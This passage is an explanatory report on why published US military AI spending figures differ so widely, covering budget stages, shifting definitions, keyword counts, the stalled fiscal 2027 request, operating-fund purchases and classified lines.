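# Why military AI spending figures are unreliable, and which other indicators track capability

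## What a military AI spending figure measures

Military AI spending figures are estimates of what armed forces pay for artificial intelligence. Military AI here means software that performs perception, prediction, language or decision tasks for armed forces, along with the systems around it, though analysts disagree about where to draw the line. Governments, analysts and market researchers all publish estimates, which can differ more than tenfold. For fiscal 2025, the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) asked Congress for about $1.8 billion for AI, according to DefenseScoop's *Why the Pentagon didn’t request higher funding for AI in fiscal 2025* (2024). Deltek, which sells market research to government contractors, searched the same year's request for AI-related keywords and arrived at $20.9 billion, in *Examining AI-Related Programs in the FY 2025 Defense RDT&E and Procurement Budget*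 (2024).

### What armed forces use AI for

Much of the work is mundane. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review by the US Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes several current systems. Maven, which the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency runs, analyses overhead imagery and picks out possible targets for people to assess. The Army's Cyclops uses computer vision to improve targeting on the XM-30, a new infantry combat vehicle. The Air Force developed NIPRGPT, a chatbot similar to ChatGPT, for staff across the department. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) adds software that forecasts equipment failures and software that matches personnel to jobs by skill.

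A spending total adds all of these together. A dollar for the chatbot counts the same as a dollar for the targeting aid, although the two affect a force's capability (what it can do with AI in operations) very differently.

### One dollar through the US budget

The Pentagon publishes its budget request line by line, so outsiders can trace AI funding through most stages of the budget process. The first stage is the request itself, which is what the president asks Congress to provide and makes no money available. Congress then usually acts through two kinds of law, which the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) distinguishes in its guide to budget terms. An authorisation act sets up or continues a programme and may recommend a funding level. An appropriation act provides the legal authority to spend.

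The fiscal year runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named after the year in which it ends. Congress often fails to pass appropriations by 1 October. It can then pass a continuing resolution, which typically continues funding at about the previous year's rate. Continuing resolutions funded all of fiscal 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *FY2025 Defense Appropriations* (2025) records, so the request behind both of the opening figures never became a regular defence appropriations act.

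Most defence money is discretionary, meaning it comes through the annual appropriation acts, but Congress can also provide mandatory funding in a separate budget law passed through a procedure called reconciliation. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested $29.5 billion this way for an "Artificial Intelligence Arsenal". The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) has a table that lists each request beside the amounts in the House and Senate bills. As of 3 September 2026, the House and Senate columns for the Arsenal were blank.

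After Congress appropriates money, the White House budget office has to release it to the department. The department can then obligate it, which means legally committing it, for example by signing a contract. The authority to obligate research money expires after two years under section 3131 of Title 10 of the US Code, reproduced in FedLexGraph's *Chapter 207*. It usually lasts three years for procurement money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and typically one year for money for day-to-day operations.

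The last stage is the outlay, when the government pays. The White House (2026) budget guide issued in April puts the lag between obligation and payment at one to three weeks for salaries and up to several years for major procurement. The law cancels any amount still unpaid five years after the authority expires. Under these rules, the president requested a research dollar in the fiscal 2025 budget in March 2024, the department could commit it as late as September 2026, and the contractor could receive it as late as September 2031. "What the United States spent on military AI in 2025" might mean the amount at any of these stages, and the amounts will differ.

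Contract ceilings are not part of this sequence. A ceiling, or potential value, is the most a buyer could order under a contract, and it commits the government to little or nothing by itself. In July 2025, the Pentagon signed agreements with four leading AI companies, each with a ceiling of $200 million. Across all federal AI contracts, Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* found $7.2 billion obligated against $91.8 billion of potential value.

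### Why AI appears in every account

Congress funds the Pentagon through separate accounts for different types of activity. Research, development, test and evaluation (RDT&E) pays for inventing and testing new technology. Procurement buys finished equipment in quantity. Operation and maintenance pays for day-to-day operations, including fuel, repairs, training and many service contracts.

Spending on a truck follows a fairly clear order. Engineers design it with research money, the Army buys a few thousand with procurement money, and units keep them running with operating money. According to the Congressional Research Service (2021), programmes generally draw on RDT&E funds during development and procurement funds afterwards.

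AI does not fit this sequence well. Officials on the Army's Project Linchpin, which builds shared AI infrastructure, told GAO that developing a system for five years and then maintaining it does not reflect how AI works. A model needs monitoring and often retraining for as long as it is used, so development continues throughout its use. Agencies also tend to license AI as a continuing service, where they would once have bought a product. One proposal for the XM-30 vehicle included a licence fee of around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet, before the cost of the vehicles themselves. The Army rejected the proposal, but if it had accepted, a large part of the AI's price would have been an annual running cost, which a figure covering only development and purchase would have missed.

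AI is also funded within larger programmes, so the cost of a drone's AI, for example, is counted in the cost of the drone. In April 2021 the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then its central AI office, gave Congress an inventory of 685 projects and budget lines that included AI work. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an audit of the department's AI strategies and inventory, explains that the center could not give a total cost because AI has no line of its own in the budget documents.

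The existing counts lean heavily towards research. Nextgov's *DOD's AI portfolio skews toward research, GAO reports* (2022) reports that only about 39 of the Navy's 215 projects in the 2021 inventory drew on procurement money, and $19.8 billion of Deltek's $20.9 billion is in the RDT&E account. This is partly because much military AI was, and still is, under development. But both counts also relied on research and procurement documents and left out almost all general operating money, so neither shows how much the forces were already spending to run AI.

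### From money to capability

Even an exact spending figure would measure only the first step toward military capability. Money buys chips or rented computing power, data, and people with the skills to use them. Those inputs produce a trained model, which engineers build into a system that a military unit can use. The unit then takes that system into operations, where it may or may not help.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a study of AI for weapon systems, shows how much can go wrong in developing and deploying AI, using the example of software that recognises enemy submarines. A navy has to gather many images of different submarines and have staff label them. It also needs enough computing power to train a model on the images, and staff to check the model's answers and correct the training when it errs. The navy may then find that the software is hard to install on its existing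 ships and aircraft, which were not designed for AI, or that crews do not trust it.

GAO found that Pentagon programmes had trouble at each of these points. They had too little usable data and too few skilled workers, they struggled to fit AI to older weapons, and promising research often failed to reach its users. Most of the department's AI for warfighting was still in development in early 2022, nearly five years after it launched Maven. That finding is old for a fast-moving field, but several years of budgets had already included money for those projects.

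An AI model can become less useful after it is fielded, but the recorded spending on it stays the same. A model performs well on data like those it learned from but may perform worse on other data, a problem known as model drift. GAO gives the example of a maintenance model that learns from vehicles in the desert and then has to predict faults in vehicles in a wetter climate.

What the money buys also depends on how well contracts are managed, which spending figures don't show. Maven's officials told GAO that the Pentagon first funded the project without well-defined requirements so that it could get new tools quickly, and that as a result they could not hold vendors to their weekly deliverables. They wrote tighter terms into later contracts.

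A spending figure can also understate capability, because a force that licenses a commercial model benefits from research it didn't fund, and its budget shows only the licence. Companies worldwide invested more than $250 billion in AI in 2024, according to a Stanford University estimate quoted by GAO. That is over a hundred times the Pentagon's AI request for fiscal 2025.

Money still matters. A force that pays for no data, computing power or specialists, and gets none from anyone else, will not field much AI, and a steep rise in outlays over several years is decent evidence that something is under way. But the inference from money to capability weakens at each step between them, and a budget request comes before the first step. According to the White House guide, "the budget measures only costs".

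### Validity and reliability

Two ideas from measurement theory, validity and reliability, help sort these complaints. A figure is valid if it measures what its user wants to know, and reliable if two people counting separately would get the same number.

Outlays are a valid measure of what a government has paid but a poor measure of what its army can do. Budget requests are not a very good guide to intentions either. The Pentagon requested $1.8 billion for AI in both fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025. Officials told DefenseScoop that AI was as high a priority as ever and that the request was flat because of legal caps on federal spending, which Congress had agreed in 2023. Officials had an incentive to deny that interest was flagging, but the caps were real.

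GAO surveyed 39 organisations across the Pentagon and found no consistent definition of AI or method for identifying, tracking or reporting it. According to GAO's follow-up on the audit, the department issued a common vocabulary in September 2023, but the more than elevenfold gap for fiscal 2025 appeared after that. The Pentagon has also still not obtained a clean audit opinion, which is an auditor's statement that an organisation's accounts are sound. GAO considers fixing the underlying weaknesses critical to reliable financial information.

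A measure can have one of these qualities without the other. A script that adds up every budget line containing the words "machine learning" will return the same total every time it runs, so it is highly reliable, but the total may have little to do with AI in the field. An experienced officer's judgement of whether a unit's targeting software works is close to what an outsider wants to know, but a second officer might well disagree.

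### Five tests for an indicator

An indicator, or proxy, is something observable that stands in for something an outsider cannot observe directly. Spending is one possible indicator, along with computing power, contracts, hiring, publications and evidence of use in the field. Five tests show where each is strong and where it fails.

*Coverage* is the share of the relevant activity that an indicator includes. A count that omits operating accounts and classified programmes has poor coverage, and the problem is worse when nobody can estimate how much is missing. The Pentagon could not make that estimate for its 2021 inventory.

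*Timeliness* is how soon the evidence appears after the activity it describes. Timelier budget figures tend to be less accurate, because the request comes out first and is the least certain, while outlays are firm but late. Delay matters more in AI than in most fields. GAO cites another Stanford estimate that the computing power used to train notable models doubles about every five months, which compounds to a factor of nearly 30 over two years.

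*Resistance to concealment or inflation* matters because governments hide some programmes from rivals. Offices seeking funding and companies seeking investors also have reason to label work "AI" when it barely involves AI. An indicator is stronger if faking it would be expensive.

*Comparability* between countries means that the same number represents the same thing in each. Legislatures use different budget stages and accounts, governments publish different amounts of detail, and the same sum hires more engineers in one country than in another. An indicator may track changes within one country well but still be useless for ranking two countries.

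*Closeness to fielded performance* describes where an indicator falls between spending and results. A budget request is furthest from results, and an appropriation is slightly closer. A delivered system is much closer. Evidence that troops have used the system in operations and that it worked is the closest, but it is also the evidence armed forces have most reason to keep secret.

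## How the definition of AI changes the total

Anyone totaling military AI spending must first decide which items count as AI. That decision can affect the total far more than a year's change in spending does. The main difficulty is deciding how much of the hardware around the software to include.

When the Joint AI Center compiled its 2021 inventory of 685 projects and budget lines, it sorted them into core AI, AI enabled and AI enabling, categories taken from the National Security Commission on AI. The Pentagon considers its definitions sensitive, so GAO's *DOD Should Improve Strategies, Inventory Process, and Collaboration Guidance* (2022) leaves them out. On a plain reading, training a model to recognise tanks is core AI, the drone that carries the model is AI enabled, and the data centre used to train it is AI enabling. Drones and data centres cost much more than most models, so a total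 that includes them will be much larger. Over six budgets, the headline US figure has gone from mostly core AI to mostly drones and then to mostly data centres.

### The official US series

The Pentagon requested $874 million for AI in fiscal 2022, up from $841 million a year earlier. In its budget announcement, the Department of Defense (2021) listed the sum under science and technology, next to microelectronics and 5G. A Joint AI Center official told GAO that these requests covered the center's operating budget and some other AI development and purchases, but not all of the department's AI investment. According to the American Institute of Physics, the Pentagon said the $874 million would support more than 600 AI efforts. That averages less than $1.5 million per effort, which might pay for a small software team but not for a large equipment purchase.

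Reports differ on how much the Pentagon requested for AI in its 2023 budget. When the request came out in March 2022, the Pentagon's comptroller (its chief financial officer), Michael McCord, said the department was "still arm wrestling the database" for the exact amount, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon’s largest ever RDT&E budget request reflects AI prioritization* (2022). GAO's *DOD Needs Department-Wide Guidance to Inform Acquisitions* (2023), citing a Pentagon budget overview from April 2022, gives $1.1 billion "to directly support" AI efforts. DefenseScoop (2023) quoted a passage in which GAO called this sum "core AI". But a U.S. Air Force article on Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin's presentation of the same budget gave $2 billion for AI research, and Elkind (2023), in *Pentagon’s $1.8 billion AI request keeps US in ‘race to achieve superiority’*, reported for Fox News that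 the 2023 request had no dollar figure for AI.

The Pentagon's AI figure was $1.8 billion for both 2024 and 2025. The 2025 budget overview, quoted by DefenseScoop, counted workforce development and department-wide data management as well as AI software. Some of the increase since 2023 may therefore come from a broader definition of AI. Outsiders could not check this because Pentagon officials could not immediately list the programmes included. According to C4ISRNET (2024), McCord told reporters that AI was "in so many places" that the figure did not necessarily reflect its impact, and promised an accurate inventory as soon as possible. In both years, the Pentagon published a separate figure of $1.4 billion for Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), its effort to connect forces on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace.

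In 2026 the label changed. The trade press reported a request of $13.4 billion for "AI and autonomy", more than seven times the previous AI figure. But the Department of Defense's *Defense Budget Overview* (2025) gives that sum for "autonomous and remotely operated systems", which takes in drones that a person flies from the ground. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025) breaks it down:

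- $9.4 billion for aerial drones
- $1.7 billion for maritime systems
- $734 million for underwater systems
- $210 million for ground vehicles
- $1.2 billion for software and integration across domains

Vehicles and vessels thus account for about 90% of the money. The magazine describes $200 million for AI and automation as additional, but the listed parts add up to about $13.2 billion without it and $13.4 billion with it, so the total probably already includes it. The Pentagon's overview has a paragraph on AI, which it calls "an overlaying capability that will pervade every system", but gives no dollar figure to update the previous year's $1.8 billion.

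The Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, published an AI figure again for 2027. The summary in its *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) lists $58.5 billion for AI and CJADC2 together. A later chapter calls this amount an "investment in AI" and includes decision-making systems for CJADC2 in it. The largest part is $46.0 billion for computing infrastructure. Another $6.8 billion would build AI into the department's platforms, systems and workflows, and $2.2 billion would pay for AI research and development. The Maven Smart System and the Joint Fires Network, which belong to CJADC2, would receive $2.3 billion. The summary does not itemise the remaining $1.2 billion. Drones now have a separate figure of $54.0 billion, described in the same words as the $13.4 billion for 2026.

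| Fiscal year | Requested | Label | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $874 million | AI | Joint AI Center and some other AI development and purchases |
| 2023 | $1.1 billion | Core AI | Direct support for AI efforts |
| 2024 and 2025 | $1.8 billion each | AI | AI software, workforce, data management |
| 2026 | $13.4 billion | AI and autonomy | About 90% drones and other uncrewed vehicles |
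| 2027 | $58.5 billion | AI and CJADC2 | About 79% computing infrastructure |

If the labels are ignored, figures from this table can show AI funding rising 67-fold in five years, and more than thirtyfold between 2025 and 2027 alone. Much of the increase from 2025 to 2027 disappears when both totals use similar definitions. Adding CJADC2 to the 2025 figure gives $3.2 billion, and removing the new infrastructure project from the 2027 figure leaves $12.5 billion, about four times as much. Narrower categories show funding doubling in four years, from $1.1 billion for core AI in 2023 to $2.2 billion for AI research and development in 2027. These two categories may not match exactly, but they are closer to each other than either is to the headline total.

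The $46.0 billion is more than a change of label. An article on the military news site Defence Blog notes that the programme had no funding in 2025 or 2026, and that the request would pay for new computing centres. But the Pentagon was already buying AI chips. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) criticises the "fragmented, disconnected" clusters of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do much of the computing in AI, that the department had bought ad hoc. Those purchases had no separate AI infrastructure line in earlier years, so the comparison with zero funding understates what the Pentagon was already spending.

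The $46.0 billion is also a multi-year investment that appears in a single year's column. Spread over five years, for example, it would average $9.2 billion a year. A chart that compares the full amount with earlier annual requests exaggerates the increase, even if every dollar is for AI.

### Four totals from one request

The 2027 mandatory request, the part that depends on a separate budget law, shows the effect of the boundary without any change of year or source. Its section on "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy" has just four items. Adding them one at a time, from the narrowest idea of AI to the widest, gives these totals:

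| Definition | Amount added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| AI pace-setting projects | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| With AI-enabled deterrence | $2.4 billion | $2.9 billion |
| With sovereign AI infrastructure | $46.0 billion | $48.9 billion |
| With Drone Dominance | $53.6 billion | $102.5 billion |

The last total is 205 times the first. All of this funding still depends on Congress, but the definitions would affect the total in the same way if Congress had approved it.

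The pace-setting projects, which would automate work in cyber operations, intelligence reporting, manufacturing and maintenance, are the easiest to accept as AI. The $2.4 billion for AI-enabled deterrence is harder to judge. Outsiders who count it as AI are relying on its name, because the public explanation is only a sentence about accelerating "disruptive capabilities" and a note that the details are classified.

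Including infrastructure multiplies the total by almost 17. There is a good case for including it, since models need computers for both training and use, and the plan extends from large computing centres to containerised equipment for units in the field. But computers are an input to AI, and an outsider can learn little from their price about which models a force will run on them or how well those models will work. The Department of War also plans to share this infrastructure with the intelligence agencies, so some of the $46.0 billion would serve organisations outside the armed forces.

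Even the reported size of this one project depends on the document. The Congressional Research Service's table lists $29.5 billion for the infrastructure project, which the Pentagon also calls the AI Arsenal. The defence-wide procurement book lists only $4.2 billion, according to Defence Blog. That figure is so low because the book covers one type of account, and the gap between $29.5 billion and $46.0 billion probably has a similar cause. An analyst who checks only the procurement book could miss more than nine-tenths of the project's budget.

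Drone Dominance doubles the total again, and its contents are the least like AI. The Department of War divides the $53.6 billion as follows:

| Part of Drone Dominance | Request | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Asset purchases and industrial signal | $16.85 billion | Uncrewed systems for air, land and sea |
| Counter-unmanned systems | $14.4 billion | Defences against hostile drones, including interceptors |
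| Contested logistics | $13.53 billion | Leased sites, containers and transport |
| Collaborative autonomy | $4.5 billion | Software, control layers and interfaces that let machines work together |
| Force generation | $4.32 billion | Operators, exercises and sustainment |

Only collaborative autonomy, about 8% of the total, is mainly for software that lets machines act together. The other parts may well contain AI, since an interceptor might use it to recognise a target and some of the purchased drones will presumably navigate by themselves. The table does not separate the cost of that software from the cost of motors, explosives and rent.

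Someone interested in AI software could choose the relevant categories without following the nested order. The pace-setting projects and collaborative autonomy together come to $5.0 billion, or about 5% of the $102.5 billion. Adding AI-enabled deterrence brings this to $7.4 billion, or about 7%.

Still, one reasonable argument for counting the whole drone is that a navigation model has no military value until it is on an aircraft. An estimate of what an autonomous fleet costs should include the full price of each drone. But that total is misleading as a measure of how much a military is investing in AI, because a drop in battery prices would look like a cut to AI, and a purchase of 10,000 remotely piloted drones would look like a surge.

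The $58.5 billion for AI and CJADC2 includes the infrastructure and adds AI programmes from the regular budget that the mandatory table omits, but it excludes Drone Dominance. It therefore falls between the $48.9 billion and $102.5 billion totals, but covers a different set of programmes from either. The nearest 2027 equivalent of the 2026 label, "AI and autonomy", would be $112.5 billion. This adds the $54.0 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems to the $58.5 billion, assuming the two do not overlap.

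### Keyword counts

Analysts who don't want to depend on the Pentagon's labels can do a keyword count of the budget documents. They search for every budget item whose title or description contains at least one term from a list, then add up the amounts. Anyone can repeat the count, whereas officials could not immediately list what the $1.8 billion included.

For *Finding Artificial Intelligence Money in the Fiscal 2020 Budget*, Chris Cornillie, an analyst at the research service Bloomberg Government, searched 6,664 research and development activities in the fiscal 2020 request, worth $79.2 billion. He found 346 activities worth $4 billion that matched the terms "artificial intelligence", "machine learning", "deep learning", "neural network" and "predictive analytics". Adding "autonomy" and "autonomous" almost doubled the total, to 678 activities worth more than $7.9 billion.

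Deltek's count for fiscal 2025 covered procurement as well as research, so it isn't directly comparable with Bloomberg Government's. The bigger problem is that Deltek counts a programme's entire budget if any part of it uses AI, because the documents do not divide the money by technology. Suppose a $300 million missile defence programme spends $5 million on a machine learning tool. Its description mentions machine learning, so Deltek adds the whole $300 million to the AI total, which is $295 million too much. Deltek warns that its sums do not represent the full AI budget of any part of the department.

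Keyword counts also miss a good deal of AI spending. A programme to improve a missile's seeker might use machine learning to tell targets from decoys, while its budget description mentions only better target recognition. Similarly, if a supplier adds an AI feature to logistics software that the Army already licenses, the budget item may not mention it.

The Pentagon has had trouble identifying AI inside larger programmes. Its rules for reporting information technology budgets exempted projects within weapon systems, on the grounds that such spending is not readily identifiable in the budget. GAO found that only 135 of the 685 activities in the Joint AI Center's 2021 inventory had appeared in the previous information technology submission. The older process had therefore missed about four-fifths of the activities the center later found, and the center's list was also incomplete.

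Some large programmes have no budget line of their own. Defense One's *Defense Department budget request goes hard on AI, autonomy* reports that the Navy's MQ-25 Stingray, a carrier-based drone that refuels other aircraft, had no specific item in the 2026 request, partly because its components were spread across several other programmes. The article also lists $486 million for basic AI research in the Army and $582 million for Alpha-1, a department-wide effort that includes data labelling and tools for deploying models. Together, these two items are more than five times the $200 million that CDO Magazine found under AI and automation.

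A keyword total can be higher or lower than actual AI spending, because it counts whole programmes but misses embedded AI. Nobody has measured either error well enough to know which is larger. Deltek's $20.9 billion is probably much too high as an estimate of funding for AI software in research and procurement, because its programmes contain so much else. It is a better estimate of how much of the budget goes to programmes where AI plays some part, which is also what contractors looking for work want to know.

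### Can a fixed definition still show a trend?

Defenders of these figures can still argue that the trend matters more than the level. An analyst who applies the same definition every year might get the level of AI spending wrong but the trend right, as long as the error stays about the same from year to year. This is the best argument for continuing to publish such counts.

For Bloomberg Government, Cornillie also searched the 2019 request for the same five terms and found 123 activities worth $1.4 billion, so on a fixed definition AI research funding almost tripled in a year. New activities accounted for $1 billion of the 2020 total. One of them was the Joint AI Center, at $209 million, although the center already had a budget of $89 million in 2019, according to GAO. The remaining $3 billion was for 254 activities continued from 2019.

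Cornillie compared the descriptions of those activities across the two years. More than 70 had no recognisable AI component in the 2019 request but had gained AI terms by 2020. Officials may have rebranded existing work to attract money, which he discusses as "AI-washing", or some teams might have added machine learning to older analytical tools, and the descriptions alone are not enough to tell which happened.

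His numbers imply an even larger change in wording. Only 123 activities matched in 2019, so at least 131 of the 254 that carried over must have matched for the first time in 2020. If more than 70 of these had shown no sign of AI before, the rest had perhaps already involved AI under other names. For those, a fixed list of search terms would show growth even if the work had not changed. The comparison with the bathroom scale therefore fails, because the people writing the budget changed how they used the terms.

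Deltek's count has the opposite problem. Its total for 2025 was $2.4 billion below the level Congress enacted for 2023, a drop of about 10%. Over the same period the number of AI-related programmes rose, and many of the ten largest grew. Deltek traced the fall to one or two large programmes in each part of the department, such as the Army's Missile Defense Systems Integration. Many of the programmes with large cuts also seemed to include other technologies, and the documents do not show which technology lost money. The department's official AI request rose from $1.1 billion to $1.8 billion over the same two years, even though Deltek's total fell.

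Totals can also mislead when they track a single office instead of a set of words. Forecast International's *Budget Trends and the Future of AI in U.S. Defense* reports that AI appropriations rose from $10.3 million in fiscal 2022 to $320.4 million in fiscal 2023, after the new Chief Digital and AI Office took over AI oversight in 2022. It suggests that consolidation may have improved the allocation of funding. A simpler explanation is that existing budgets were combined under the new office, which could easily account for the thirtyfold rise. The office absorbed the Joint AI Center, which had a budget of $278.2 million in 2021, along with the Defense Digital Service and the Office of the Chief Data Officer.

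Even a stable definition tends to become less complete as the technology spreads. Bloomberg Government's five terms do not include "large language model" or "generative AI", so the search would miss a programme that used only those phrases. Adding them would fix the omission but make new totals hard to compare with earlier ones. If AI becomes a standard part of military software, keyword counts could also fall because budget writers may stop mentioning it, much as they rarely mention that a system uses a database.

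Comparing figures with the same label can still reveal large changes over short periods, if the contents of the figures are visible. The Pentagon requested $1.8 billion under the same label for both 2024 and 2025, which is decent evidence that it did not plan a sharp increase in that category. The figures for autonomous and remotely operated systems in 2026 and 2027 also share a label. They rise from $13.4 billion to $54.0 billion, but $39.2 billion of the second figure is the multi-year Drone Dominance investment, which includes the leased sites and containers. Without it, the 2027 figure is $14.8 billion, about 10% more than in 2026.

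A list of programmes would give a more reliable trend than a list of words. An analyst could read the same programmes' descriptions every year, estimate what share of the work is AI, and record new programmes separately. Cornillie's check on the 254 older activities was a step in this direction. The work is slow, and two analysts would not always agree about the shares. A single budget line with stable contents would be easier to follow. Sovereign AI infrastructure could become one from 2027 if the Pentagon keeps the line and does not move its older computing budgets into it.

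## Unspent requests, general operating funds and classified budget lines

Even if a budget line always covered the same things, it would show only part of what the United States spends on military AI. Most published figures are requests that Congress may refuse, so they can overstate spending. They also leave out classified AI and AI that commands buy with general operating funds, which can make them too low. The 2027 budget has all three problems, and each may be worth billions of dollars.

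### The fate of the 2027 request

Most of the AI money in the 2027 request depended on a reconciliation law that Congress had not passed by early December 2026, two months into the fiscal year. The Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion, up from $225.9 million in 2026, for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the office that would receive the Drone Dominance money. The Department of War's overview of the mandatory request shows that $53.6 billion of this, about 98%, was to come through reconciliation. All of the $46.0 billion for AI infrastructure was also to come through reconciliation.

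Reconciliation lets a majority party pass a budget law without the other party's votes. Republicans had used it twice since 2025, and the administration was counting on a third bill with $350 billion for defence. Myers (2026) reported in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* that the bill's passage was in doubt by October and that start-up money for a planned Autonomous Warfare Command was to come from it too.

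Democrats then won the House in the November elections, which gave Republicans until early January to pass anything on their own. Within days, McDougall (2026), in *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown*, judged that reconciliation was probably no longer an option. Santaliz (2026), in *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0*, reported that Jodey Arrington, the outgoing chair of the House Budget Committee, did not believe the Senate's plan could pass the House without offsetting spending cuts. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, still called reconciliation an option but also wanted to explore a deal with Democrats.

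Senate appropriators had meanwhile moved some of the money into the regular budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of the bill it released in November, counts nearly $69 billion that the administration had requested as mandatory funding and that the bill would provide as annual appropriations. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group would get an additional $3 billion, bringing its total to about $4 billion with the roughly $1 billion in the regular request. That is 7% of what the Pentagon wanted but almost 18 times the group's 2026 budget, so the bill would look like a steep cut compared with the request and a steep increase compared with the previous year's appropriation.

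The committee's numbers also limit how much the bill could provide for AI infrastructure. The bill would spend $40.6 billion on new multiyear munitions contracts, $9.4 billion on the Golden Dome missile defence project and $5.7 billion on F-35 fighters, all of which the administration seems to have requested as mandatory money. Subtracting these and the $3 billion for drones from the $69 billion leaves about $10 billion. AI infrastructure would get less than a quarter of its $46.0 billion even if it received all of that.

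In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee objects on practical grounds to paying for long-term programmes through reconciliation, because continuing resolutions do not extend such funding and the Pentagon has been slow to use it. Almost a year after Congress passed the 2025 reconciliation law, the department had obligated only half of the money. At that pace, a fully funded AI infrastructure project would have about $23 billion under contract after its first year.

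The government is running on a continuing resolution that lasts until 11 December, according to *House defers potential shutdown with a stopgap spending bill* (Heckman, 2026). The resolution continues funding at the previous year's rate, so the AI infrastructure line, which had no money in 2026, gets nothing. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group would get about $45 million for the 72 days, unless the law makes an exception for it. On 3 December, Thune took a procedural step towards combining another stopgap with the annual defence authorisation act, according to *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026). The two parties had not settled a full-year defence budget.

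The Pentagon has continued planning without the money. A memo of 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). According to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate his existing authority if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation. Work can therefore continue after a failed request, using reassigned staff and existing budgets, although probably on a much smaller scale.

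### Why one computing programme has three prices

The Pentagon's planned AI computing centres have appeared in print at $46.0 billion, $29.5 billion and $4.2 billion. All three numbers are correct, but they cover different parts of the programme. A table at the end of the Department of War's overview divides the money among three budget lines:

| Amount | Organisation | Account | Title of the budget line |
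|---|---|---|---|
| $29.5 billion | Office of the Secretary of Defense (OSD) | Procurement | Major Equipment, OSD |
| $12.3 billion | Defense Information Systems Agency | Operation and maintenance | Defense Information Systems Agency |
| $4.2 billion | Defense Information Systems Agency | Procurement | Sovereign Artificial Intelligence (AI) Infrastructure |

Defence Blog reported $4.2 billion, the only line with the programme's name. That figure comes from the procurement book, which leaves out the $12.3 billion in operating money. The $29.5 billion is also procurement money, in the same account as the $4.2 billion, but a reader could easily overlook it because its line title, "Major Equipment, OSD", doesn't mention AI.

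The middle figure comes from budget documents that describe an "AI Arsenal initiative" with a spending plan of $29.5 billion. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* and a Congressional Research Service table both use this number. DefenseScoop added that the Arsenal's mandatory funds would also help the Pentagon set up a National Security Investment Fund. The Department of War's table lists $1.0 billion for the fund separately, but in the same general equipment line as the Arsenal. An analyst who counted the entire line as AI spending would overstate the line's AI spending by that amount.

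The full $46.0 billion is the best figure for the Pentagon's request, since it includes equipment costs and a large operating budget. Some of the operating money would probably pay contractors to run their own computing centres, which the plan allows. Only 9% of the total is in a budget line with AI in its title, so a keyword search of line titles would miss the other $41.8 billion. A search of the full descriptions might find it, if the search also covered the operating accounts.

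Similarly, the Department of War put the entire $53.6 billion for Drone Dominance in a research line for advanced components and prototypes, although the money would also buy drones in quantity, lease logistics sites and train operators. Someone who adds up research accounts to estimate the Pentagon's investment in new technology would count all of these costs as research.

### AI bought with operating money

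Commands can also buy AI without any request for AI funding. Lackey (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, an article on the military affairs site War on the Rocks, that the Pentagon pays for most of its fielded command software from operation and maintenance accounts. He argues that Congress should create a budget line for AI software. He works for Onebrief, which sells AI-enabled planning software to several US combatant commands, and he acknowledges the company's commercial interest in such funding. That interest is a reason for caution about his proposal, but his description of how the Pentagon pays is more credible because it fits what GAO found about agencies licensing AI as a continuing service.

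The Pentagon has a special appropriation for software, but Lackey describes it as a limited pilot. When a command renews a software licence from its operating account, the budget documents usually don't list the cost separately, so an outsider cannot tell whether the command spent the money on an AI planning tool or on more flying hours.

The war with Iran has put pressure on these accounts. In May 2026 the Pentagon's acting comptroller told House appropriators that operations had cost $29 billion, a figure the department acknowledged was incomplete. The head of the Navy said the service was already cutting exercises and flight hours. AI licences compete with these activities for the same money. If a command drops an AI planning tool to pay for fuel, military AI spending falls, but none of the published AI figures change.

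Emergency funding could cause the opposite error. In June the White House asked Congress for $87.6 billion, including $67.1 billion for defence, of which $17.3 billion was for operating costs. Lackey found no dedicated funding for AI software. The closest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", with no further detail. A command could still use its share of the operating money to renew AI licences, and this spending would be just as hard to identify.

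Nobody has published a good estimate of the total. The Joint AI Center was responsible for counting the Pentagon's AI, but GAO notes that the gap in its 2021 inventory extended even to the center's own operating budget.

Weak accounting makes the problem worse. In November 2026 the Pentagon failed its annual financial audit for the ninth time in a row, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organising finances* (2026). Of the department's 25 separately audited organisations, 14 passed, up from 11 a year earlier, and those 14 hold 56% of its assets. But the department still has about 149 financial management systems, some of which run on 50-year-old code. Congress has given it until fiscal 2028 to pass.

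A failed audit means that the Pentagon cannot yet prove its accounts are sound as a whole, not that the missing AI money has been lost or stolen. Passing would make its outlays and obligations more trustworthy, but it would not produce a total for AI spending. An auditor could confirm that a command spent $40 million on software licences without checking how many of the products used machine learning. The department now uses AI tools from Palantir and xAI to reconcile its accounts, and a clean audit opinion would not show what share of its spending went on them.

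### What classification hides

The 2027 request includes $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence", an item that is almost entirely secret. That is more than the Pentagon's whole official AI request for 2025. The Department of War assigns the money to a research line called "Multi-Domain Joint Operations", a title that doesn't mention AI.

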